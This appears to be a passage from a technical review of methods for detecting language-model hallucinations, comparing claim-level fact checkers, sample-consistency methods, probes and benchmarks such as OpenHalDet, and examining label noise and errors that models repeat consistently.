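Checking claims one at a time misses errors in how they fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In the true story, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version has the same events but puts the outing first, so the outing appears to have provoked the violence.

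One test used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. FActScore distinguished the true summaries from the false ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.45 out of 100. It checks each fact separately, and each event on its own matches the source, so it had little way to detect the wrong order. Methods that check whole sentences reached at most 57, and GPT-4o-mini reached 64 when it read the full summary and source together.

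A stronger current model would probably do better at reading the two texts together. But splitting a text into atomic claims discards the order of events, so no model can then judge it, however capable. Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose checking the order of events as well as the events themselves, and this beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

Leaving something out can have a similar effect. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England in which every sentence is true. It covers her exclusion from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she came back into it and became queen. FActScore cannot penalise this omission. F1@K would penalise it only if the answer had too few facts overall, because it counts facts regardless of their importance.

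### Claims that no source covers

A checker that extracts every statement will also try to verify opinions. Of the 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, five were subjective, often because it had copied praise from a Wikipedia article. Suppose Ruth Hale's biography also described her as an inspiring teacher. Counting that as a fifth, unsupported claim would lower the biography's score from 50% to 40%, even though it added no factual error.

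VeriScore avoids this by ignoring content that nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and fiction. GPT-4's biographies contained about two checkable claims per sentence, while its short stories contained 0.03. But an answer that is mostly advice could get a perfect score based on two incidental facts, even if the advice is bad.

Other claims are true or false but have no public source. A web search can't confirm what was said at a private meeting or what a company's internal sales figures were. A laboratory result from this morning won't be on the web yet, and older pages may contradict it. Giving the checker the right records sometimes solves this problem. For an agent that acts over many steps, these records include the outputs and logs of its tools.

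Reasoning steps are even harder to check. An answer might correctly state that a drug lowers blood pressure and that a patient has low blood pressure, then conclude that the drug is safe for this patient. A search could support both facts, but no page will confirm or deny a conclusion about one particular patient. A checker that only looks for matching statements will therefore return "not found" for the one claim that could do harm.

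## Which approach finds more errors when all are tested on the same answers?

A detector's score depends on which model wrote the answers, which questions the researchers chose, and how they decided which answers were wrong. Most of the scores in the previous sections come from tests that differ in all three, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. A fair comparison requires running the detectors on the same answers with the same labels. Only a few studies do this, and fewer still compare methods that use repeated answers with methods that check outside sources.

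### Twenty samples or one Wikipedia paragraph

The best-controlled comparison is an extra experiment in the 2023 SelfCheckGPT paper. In the main experiments, Manakul and colleagues scored each sentence of a GPT-3 biography against 20 samples. In the extra one, they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article and kept the biographies, human labels and scoring methods the same.

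The table gives two results for each scoring method, both on a scale of 100. The correlation measures how closely a method's average score for a passage follows the human labels. The hard test result is the AUC-PR for finding wholly false sentences in passages that GPT-3 didn't make up entirely. Random guessing would score 29.72 on this test.

| Scoring method | Correlation, samples | Correlation, Wikipedia | Hard test, samples | Hard test, Wikipedia |
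|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 58.18 | 58.71 | 45.96 | 40.62 |
| Question answering | 61.07 | 57.26 | 40.06 | 45.40 |
| Rarest word | 64.71 | 28.67 | 41.04 | 31.47 |
| NLI | 74.14 | 78.84 | 45.17 | 48.14 |
| Prompt | 78.32 | 85.90 | 53.19 | 65.26 |

The prompt method, in which a language model decides whether the text supports the sentence, gained the most from using the Wikipedia paragraph. The share of the variation in human scores that a straight line accounts for (the squared correlation) rose from 61% to 74%. This makes sense because the paragraph can contradict a false birthplace that most of the samples repeat. On the easier task of finding every false sentence, the AUC-PR rose only from 93.42 to 93.59, because the samples already exposed most of what GPT-3 invented. The paragraph helped mainly with passages that mixed true and false statements.

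NLI gained less, and on the easier task it fell slightly, from 92.50 to 91.18. This may be because the method can mistake an omission for a contradiction. With 20 samples, some will probably mention the omitted fact and bring the average back down, but with a single paragraph there is no other text to offset the mistake.

Using a more reliable text hardly changed BERTScore's correlation, and BERTScore did worse on the hard test. It measures how similar two sentences are, so it barely distinguishes "She was born in Leeds in 1931" from "She was born in Hull in 1931", even when the text it compares against has the right city.

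The rarest-word method performed far worse, which Manakul and colleagues attribute to having too little text to build even a simple language model. GPT-3's passages averaged 185 tokens, so 20 samples contain about 3,700. In that much text, a well-supported word can appear 20 times and an invented one not at all, but in a single paragraph most words appear once or never. The method scores each sentence by its rarest word, and nearly every sentence, true or false, will contain a word that the paragraph doesn't use.

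Outside knowledge therefore helped when the comparison method could assess meaning, but made little difference or even hurt when the method only matched words. The experiment also favored Wikipedia. Manakul and colleagues supplied the right article, which a live system would have to find first, and they chose their subjects from the fifth of the collection with the longest opening paragraphs.

### Sixteen detectors on one set of answers

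*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of sample comparison against single-response checks. The researchers gave questions from 17 datasets to four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each answer, they saved the text, the token probabilities, the hidden states and five extra samples drawn at temperature 1. All 16 detectors used this saved material. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The researchers excluded the abstentions.

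These are the AUROCs of six detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Question answering | Mathematics | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.588 | 0.545 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's own verdict | 0.716 | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.638 | 0.832 |
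| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | Five samples | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples and their probabilities | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labelled examples | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.932 |

The question-answering result is an average over eight datasets, and the mathematics and code results are averages over two each. The tool-call test covers only single calls, such as a request to a weather service, so it is weak evidence about agents that work over many steps.

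SAPLMA, the trained classifier, leads in all four columns. Of the detectors that need no training, SelfCheckGPT is the best at mathematics but close to chance on code. Its NLI model learned from pairs of ordinary sentences, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one Python function to entail another. The BERTScore variant of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.674 on code with the same samples, which suggests that the samples were informative and the NLI model was the problem.

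Perplexity did surprisingly well on tool calls. Their format leaves little choice of wording, so a low token probability likely reflects uncertainty about which tool to call or what inputs to give it.

The average for question answering hides a large difference between general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are again the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

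| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.920 | 0.666 |
| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.616 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.878 | 0.551 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.551 |
| SAPLMA | 0.917 | 0.769 |

On trivia questions (TriviaQA), comparing the text of five sampled answers worked as well as SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internals. Every detector did worse on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), but SAPLMA's score fell the least. The TruthfulQA figures are less certain because they come from far fewer answers. For the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues had 154 test answers from TruthfulQA and 1,964 from TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, perplexity scored 0.558 (95% confidence interval 0.464 to 0.644) and SAPLMA scored 0.752 (0.676 to 0.820). These intervals don't overlap, so SAPLMA's lead over perplexity is too large to be explained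 by which questions were in the test.

All the detectors did poorly on summaries. On Llama-3.1-8B's one-sentence summaries of news articles, the best detector scored 0.677, SelfCheckGPT with NLI 0.644 and semantic entropy 0.521. The article was in the prompt, but none of the detectors compares the summary with it. A small fact-checking model such as MiniCheck makes this comparison and would have been the obvious choice to test. OpenHalDet includes no knowledge checks, with or without a search, so its results can't show how they rank against the other methods.

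### How much the ranking depends on the model

The best detector that needs no training was different for each of three models. Averaged over all 17 datasets, SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore scored highest for Llama-3.2-3B (0.69), perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B (0.73), and self-evaluation for Qwen3-14B (0.71). Someone who chose a detector by testing it on one of these models could easily have the wrong detector after switching to another.

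Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is generally more informative than asking the model for its confidence. This holds for the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. But on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which they tested on seven of the datasets, stated confidence beat SelfCheckGPT with NLI on all seven. It scored 0.804 against 0.720 on TriviaQA, and 0.732 against 0.628 on TruthfulQA. Results from one larger model can't establish a trend, but they are reason to doubt that a ranking from small models applies to the far larger ones most people use.

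Some of the benchmark's figures for Qwen3-8B are best ignored. Perplexity is calculated from the main answer and LN-entropy from the probabilities of the samples, yet their AUROCs are identical on 13 of the 17 datasets. Scores based on different evidence would hardly ever match to the last digit. When the samples' probabilities are missing, the software calculates LN-entropy from the main answer, which would produce this match because both scores would then rank the answers in the same order.

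Li and colleagues also decide whether a high score means "risky" or "safe" after seeing the labels of the test answers, so none of the AUROCs is below 0.5. Nobody can do this with unchecked answers, and it raises the scores of weak detectors on small tests. One of the two code datasets has only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, 10 in one class and 23 in the other. On a test of that size, the AUROC of random guessing differs from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. Reversing the scores whenever the AUROC is below 0.5 therefore gives random guessing an average AUROC of about 0.59.

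### What the trained detectors had to learn from

SAPLMA's lead also needs a qualification, because it trains on labelled answers, while perplexity and SelfCheckGPT do not. Li and colleagues split every dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so when SAPLMA scores a trivia answer, it has already been trained on labelled trivia answers from the same model.

A classifier has an advantage when it has been trained on marked answers to similar questions, which is realistic for a company that has marked thousands of its chatbot's answers. The advantage is smaller on a new kind of question, as Farquhar and colleagues found with a simpler classifier. OpenHalDet doesn't test a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

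Two other detectors show that neither hidden states nor labels are enough by themselves. CCS looks in the hidden states for a pattern that gives a statement and its opposite contrasting scores, and uses labels only to decide which end of the scale means "false". It scored 0.555 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. The ICR Probe trains on labels, using measurements of how hidden states and attention change between layers, and scored 0.607. Averaging weak detectors like these with stronger ones hides how much access to a model's internals can help. For Llama-3.2-3B, the white-box detectors averaged 0.659, close to the grey-box (0.665) and black-box (0.661) averages. The best white-box detector reached 0.755, which matters more than the average to someone choosing a single detector.

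That detector was MIND, which averaged between 0.74 and 0.76 on each of the four models. MIND originally created its own training data without human labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's labels so it would work on every kind of task. They similarly trained the semantic entropy probe to predict whether an answer was wrong instead of whether its entropy was high. The probe's score of 0.810 on question answering is therefore not evidence for the method Kossen and colleagues proposed.

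### Why semantic entropy did so badly

Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in the 2024 tests but only 0.625 on question answering here. Li and colleagues report one change to the method but don't test how much it affected the score. Other results can narrow down the causes of the gap.

The newer language model probably did not cause the poor result. Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.79 for semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and Du measured 0.807, both with ten samples.

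Using five samples instead of ten may explain part of the drop. In Li and Du's experiments with a related method, going from ten samples to five lowered the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.775. A similar loss here would account for about a fifth of the drop.

On trivia, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.920 and semantic entropy 0.709 with the same five samples and the same NLI model, so the samples weren't bad. SelfCheckGPT has one advantage because it compares the samples with the tested answer. If all five samples are "Paris" and the tested answer is "Lyon", SelfCheckGPT flags the answer, while the entropy is zero. But semantic entropy ignored the tested answer in 2024 too, so this difference can't explain why its score fell.

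The remaining explanations are guesses:

- **The NLI model.** Li and colleagues used one called RoBERTa because the DeBERTa model they wanted didn't run on their system. SelfCheckGPT needs the NLI model to notice contradictions. Semantic entropy needs it to recognise that two answers entail each other, and RoBERTa may be worse at that, particularly with one-word answers. The description of the method also doesn't mention adding the question to each answer, which Farquhar and colleagues considered necessary.
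- **The weights.** OpenHalDet weights each sample by the probability of the whole sequence. Farquhar and colleagues adjusted for length by averaging over the tokens. Suppose two long answers disagree and their total log-probabilities are −40 and −50. Without the adjustment, the first gets 99.995% of the weight and the entropy is almost zero. This would fit the score of 0.509 on mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning step by step, but only if the software did use totals.
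- **The questions.** The eight datasets include multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues withheld such passages. On one multiple-choice science set, semantic entropy scored just 0.550. Still, 0.709 on plain trivia is also low, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation.

Rescoring the saved samples with simple counts and the original NLI model would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until then, the 0.625 result justifies checking one's own implementation carefully, but it is a weak reason to abandon the method.

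### A ranking that reversed between two versions

OpenHalDet leaves out knowledge checks, but Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, includes three. NLI verification splits an answer into claims and tests whether a supplied text entails them. Retrieval-augmented verification finds its own evidence first. A judge model assesses each claim against any supplied context and its own general knowledge. Cherif compares these with self-evaluation, self-consistency and semantic entropy, and two versions of the paper give nearly opposite results:

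| Check | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| NLI verification | 0.88 | 0.584 |
| Retrieval-augmented verification | 0.66 | 0.454 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.57 | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | 0.56 | 0.638 |
| Language model as judge | 0.55 | 0.510 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.527 |

In the earlier version, four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 24 questions, eight from each of three datasets. In the later one, four smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, answered 150 questions each, for a total of 600 answers. The averaging method also changed. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

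The 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing what text the NLI verifier was given. Cherif defines it as the passage most similar to the claim in "the input context". For Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, that is a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, so the verifier had perfect retrieval. The other two datasets, TruthfulQA and a set of school science questions, normally come without passages. Yet the verifier scored a perfect 1.00 on TruthfulQA for all four models. If the context included the reference answers, the verifier was comparing claims with the correct answers. Otherwise, it is unclear what it checked the claims against.

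Eight answers are also far too few. With four right and four wrong, there are 16 pairs to compare, and each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by 0.0625. If only one of the eight is wrong, a detector that guesses at random gets a perfect score one time in eight. Cherif also drew only two samples per question, which put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Two samples either agree or disagree, so the entropy can take only two values when each sample counts equally.

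The later version has more answers, but Cherif's main ranking pools them across all three datasets, which rewards a detector for recognising which dataset a question came from. On TruthfulQA, 93% of the small models' answers were wrong, compared with 2.5% on the science questions. With 200 answers from each of those two datasets, a detector that flagged every TruthfulQA answer and no science answer, regardless of content, would have an AUROC of about 0.95 over the two.

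Averaging over separate combinations of model and dataset avoids this and moves self-consistency into first place, at 0.686, partly because it scored 0.932 on the science questions. But that score is based on only five wrong answers, all from one model. The other three models made no mistakes on those questions, so AUROC can't be calculated for them.

Cherif concludes that for small models, computing power is better spent on repeated answers than on external verification. The retrieval results don't support such a general claim. The raw scores of three checks, including retrieval-augmented verification, ran in the wrong direction, and Cherif reversed them after seeing the labels. Even then, retrieval-augmented verification stayed below chance. It had given nearly the same score to every answer, which suggests that this particular system barely distinguished between them, so its result is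 weak evidence of what a working search can do. The test in the previous section, where Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the best searching system while working from memory alone, is better evidence.

### How the marking can change the ranking

These comparisons all assume that the labels are right, but even people don't fully agree on them. Two annotators independently labelled 201 of the GPT-3 sentences in the SelfCheckGPT data. Manakul and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 when the two kinds of false sentence counted as one. Where the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

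Researchers usually automate the marking in large tests. One quick way is to count how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, for example with ROUGE-L. If the reference is "KRAS G12C", the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one of two words and scores 0.50. The right answer "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the KRAS protein" contains both reference words, but its nine other words lower its score to 0.31. A pass mark of 0.4 would therefore accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

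This kind of marking penalises longer answers, so it can rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose two detectors score four invented answers. One is good at finding errors, and the other simply gives longer answers higher risk scores.

| Answer | Truth | Word-overlap label | Good detector | Length detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Right | Right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Short | Wrong | Right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
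| Long | Right | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The good detector has an AUROC of 1 and the length detector 0.75 when both are scored against the truth, but scoring them against the word-overlap labels swaps these numbers. Real detectors can unintentionally benefit from such labels in the same way. For example, a detector that uses an answer's total log-probability partly measures length, because the total falls as the answer gets longer.

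Labelling mistakes that have nothing to do with the detector's score do less damage. If half the answers are wrong and a share e of the labels in each class is flipped at random, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels are flipped, a detector with a true score of 0.90 scores 0.82, and one with a true score of 0.80 scores 0.74. The better detector still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, and a small test may no longer show that lead.

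A language model can mark answers by meaning, so it shouldn't fail the long answer about sotorasib, but it can make other mistakes. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini marks each answer using the question, any context and a list of acceptable answers. Li and colleagues warn that it may mislabel a correct answer that the list doesn't cover. This is a particular risk for code, since there are many ways to write a working function. GPT-4o-mini compares the code with reference solutions and doesn't run it, although both code datasets are built around tests that a program must pass.

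A judge model's mistakes are also unlikely to be random, and trained detectors can learn them. SAPLMA is trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels, and Li and colleagues test it against more labels from the same model. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark unusually worded answers as wrong, SAPLMA can learn to do the same and score higher as a result, while perplexity and SelfCheckGPT cannot. Nobody has measured how much of SAPLMA's lead comes from this. Having people mark a few hundred of the test answers would give an estimate.

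Small differences between detectors therefore deserve little weight. Perplexity's lead of 0.023 over SelfCheckGPT on question answering could disappear with a different judge or mix of questions. The gap of 0.21 between SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on trivia is much harder to attribute to how the answers were marked, because both detectors used the same samples and were scored against the same labels.

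## Which errors does sample comparison miss, and which correct answers does it flag?

Sample comparison misses wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, because it gives them the same low risk score as answers that are reliably right. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers behind semantic entropy, acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's press release for their paper, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

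We don't yet know how many errors repeat across answers and how many vary. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations, which vary, are a principal category of error, but they inferred this indirectly. Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary, yet it outperformed a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, which can in principle detect any kind of error. A weak classifier would also explain that result. Sorting a model's errors into repeated and varying ones and counting them would be more direct.

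### How many errors does a model repeat?

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) tested four models on factual questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, drawing three answers to each question. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, generate text from left to right. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start from a blank text and fill it in over many steps.

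A question counted as an error if none of the three answers contained the right one. The error was "repeated" if at least two of the answers matched and "varying" if all three differed. LLaDA, for example, said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when he plays football. Asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors. (It was Ennio Morricone.)

Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, and 16% to 30% for Dream. Disagreement between the three answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. These are the figures for TriviaQA:

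| Model | Repeated share of errors | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.674 |
| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.769 |

The last column follows from the other three. AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. If s is the share of errors that are repeated, the random wrong answer is a repeated error with probability s and a varying one with probability 1 − s. The overall score is therefore a weighted mean:

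AUROC (all) = s × AUROC (repeated) + (1 − s) × AUROC (varying)

For LLaDA this gives 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61, which matches the figure that Darshan and colleagues measured directly.

The detector scores higher on Dream (0.77) than on LLaDA (0.61) only because Dream repeats fewer of its mistakes. It is no better at finding repeated errors on Dream, and it is worse at finding errors that vary between answers. A detector's score could therefore rise or fall by this much from one model to another even if it finds each kind of error equally well on both.

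Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. Only LLaDA repeated its answer on 181 of these, only Dream did on 17, and both repeated their answers on only 67. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

### A partly circular result

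With three samples, an error counts as varying only if all three answers differ, which also gives it the highest possible disagreement score. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap therefore follows from the definition. To find out how much, they kept the same two groups of errors and scored them with two measures that had not been used to sort them. One compared the words of the full responses, and the other compared their sentence embeddings. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with words and 0.08–0.26 with embeddings. Varying errors were still easier to find for every model on every question set.

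Both measures used the same three responses that had been used to sort the errors. To avoid this overlap, the researchers drew 18 answers per question from LLaDA for 50 questions from each set, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA, where it was 0.07 with words and 0.02 with embeddings.

The diffusion models allowed a stricter test that compares no samples. A classifier used only data on how a single answer formed, including when each token became fixed and how confident the model was beforehand. For LLaDA, it scored about 0.1 lower on repeated errors than on other errors across all three question sets. For Dream, the gap was clear only on PopQA. Repeated errors were still partly detectable, with scores of 0.60 to 0.79.

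The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for the 59% to 77% figures. Two matching answers out of three is weak evidence of a fixed error, and when Darshan and colleagues sorted the errors using 18 samples instead of three, about a fifth of LLaDA's errors changed groups. Their rule for matching answers also counted shared words. When they instead required answers to entail each other, as semantic entropy does, the share of LLaDA's errors counted as repeated fell from 77% to 44% on TriviaQA and from 65% to 20% on PopQA.

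String matching determined which answers were labelled right or wrong. When asked for the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama answered three times that there are several such cathedrals and it couldn't determine which one was meant, and this was counted as a repeated error. Mislabelled answers seem rare among LLaDA's repeated errors, though, since a generous automated recheck of 387 of these errors on TriviaQA found only 11 that might have been right.

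A question also counted as correct if at least one of its three answers was right. A model that answered G12D, G12C and G12D about sotorasib, which targets G12C, would be counted as correct despite its high disagreement score. Counting some typical confabulations as correct in this way makes the detector look worse than it is.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, avoided most of these problems. They counted an error as consistent only if all 15 samples meant the same as the model's main answer. A language model judged correctness by meaning, and it disagreed with a human check on only 1 of 300 answers. They then tested the main types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science:

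| Detector | AUROC, consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every method scored worse on consistent errors, but semantic entropy's score fell the most, from the best of the three methods that need no training to about chance. A score below 0.5 means the consistent errors varied even less than the correct answers.

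These results also allow a rough estimate of the share of errors that were consistent in the 2024 tests of semantic entropy. If the method scores about 0.5 on consistent errors and 0.9 on the rest, its overall score of 0.790 implies that a little over a quarter of the errors were consistent. This supports the view that most errors were confabulations, at least for the models of that time.

Consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. By the weighted-mean formula, a detector's overall score would then fall as models improve, even if it stayed just as good at finding each kind of error. It is unclear whether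 the trend continues in today's much larger models.

### Agreement that depends on the prompt

All the samples come from one prompt, so anything in that prompt can bias them all the same way, including a mistake an agent wrote into its own context earlier. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often a model's answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when different versions of a prompt produce about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

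Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the medical questions in Med-HALT right, and reordering the answer options changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But when the options were reordered, Llama-2 changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama-3. Llama-2 was therefore often close to guessing, while Llama-3 more often stuck to a wrong answer.

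Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether detectors respond to an answer's stability or its correctness. They called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. They tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. For each of 16 models, they compared a detector's average score on stable and unstable answers, and separately on right and wrong answers. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, and the difference between right and wrong answers in 6. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors scored right and wrong answers significantly differently.

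They conclude that these methods detect consistency rather than correctness. Six of the 12 cases don't fit that conclusion, so it would be fairer to say that the detectors track consistency more closely than correctness. A significance test on averages also doesn't measure how well a detector ranks individual answers. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, fairly old models and basic detectors.

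*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that agreement between samples can be a poor sign of correctness on hard questions. The study collected 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so keeping only the high-agreement answers lowered the error rate by only about four percentage points.

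Some of that agreement reflected the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 settled on the same answer text in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini for only 35%. This cause of false agreement doesn't apply to open questions, which have no options to shuffle. GPQA also contains some ambiguous or mislabelled questions, which make a model look confidently wrong more often than it is.

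A model can even be sure of a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six.
2. They asked the same questions in a different setting. One prompt opened with a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.
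3. They collected the answers that were now wrong and measured the model's certainty in three ways, one of which was semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Many of the same questions produced these confident errors in both settings, so they weren't random. For Mistral-7B on trivia, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. Models trained to follow instructions were more often certain when wrong than their base versions.

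The Alice and Bob prompt is a slightly odd test because it presents Alice as the smarter student, has Bob answer the questions, and adds that Bob only needs to pass. A model that continues this text with a wrong answer may be imitating a mediocre student. But the child's request also produced confident errors, and it contains no such hint. In all these cases, the model would have answered correctly with the original wording, while more samples from the changed prompt would mostly have repeated the wrong answer. *HACK* (2025), which classifies hallucinations by what a model knows and how certain it is, also notes that different paraphrases of a question can produce both right and wrong answers.

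### Asking the question another way

One way to catch errors that a model repeats is to vary the question as well as the random seed. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "no" every time it is asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", once claiming wrongly that the number is divisible by 7 and 13. When asked "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", the same model correctly answers "yes".

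Their method has a language model write ten versions of the question and discard any whose meaning has changed. The model under test answers each version once. A language model then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair. The comparison must include the questions because "yes" to "Does 3691 have any other factors?" means the same as "no" to "Is 3691 prime?". The risk score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

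On 500 questions about whether a number was prime, rephrasing raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 from 0.659 to 0.994. On 500 questions about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, it rose from 0.561 to 0.997. These scores are much less impressive than they look, because the right answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the second. A model that answered yes to every rephrased question about primes would do just as well without testing any of the numbers.

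Two sets of open questions are a better guide to the gain, which was about 0.07 on each. Scores rose from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions. Most of the gain came from the first few rephrasings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

Rephrasing a question may reveal more errors when the system retrieves documents before answering. Ganesh and colleagues found that adding retrieval from Wikipedia made many stable errors unstable, because differently worded questions retrieved different documents. This instability is a nuisance for users but makes the errors easier to detect. Rephrasing does not reveal an error that the model makes however the question is worded, such as a misprint it learned from many web pages.

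### Asking another model

SAC3 can also put the questions to a second model and count how often its answers disagree with the original answer. On HotpotQA, using the rephrased questions with a model called Guanaco-33B raised the AUROC to 0.880, but on Natural Questions it lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.727. On the senator questions, the second model caught only 46% of the false answers, compared with 97% for rephrasing alone, because it often declined to answer.

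A second model exposes an error only if it doesn't make the same one, and published figures on how often models share errors seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. Yet in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

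Much of the difference comes from what these studies count. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly. The other two figures exclude such questions. The question format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. Two models that make up a composer can name any of thousands of people, but two that fail a four-option question have only three wrong options to choose from. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

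Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the yes-or-no case with 15 open-weight models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

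If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8%, and with 0.26 it rises to 8.2%. That 4% depends only on how accurate the two models are, so making their errors more independent can't reduce it.

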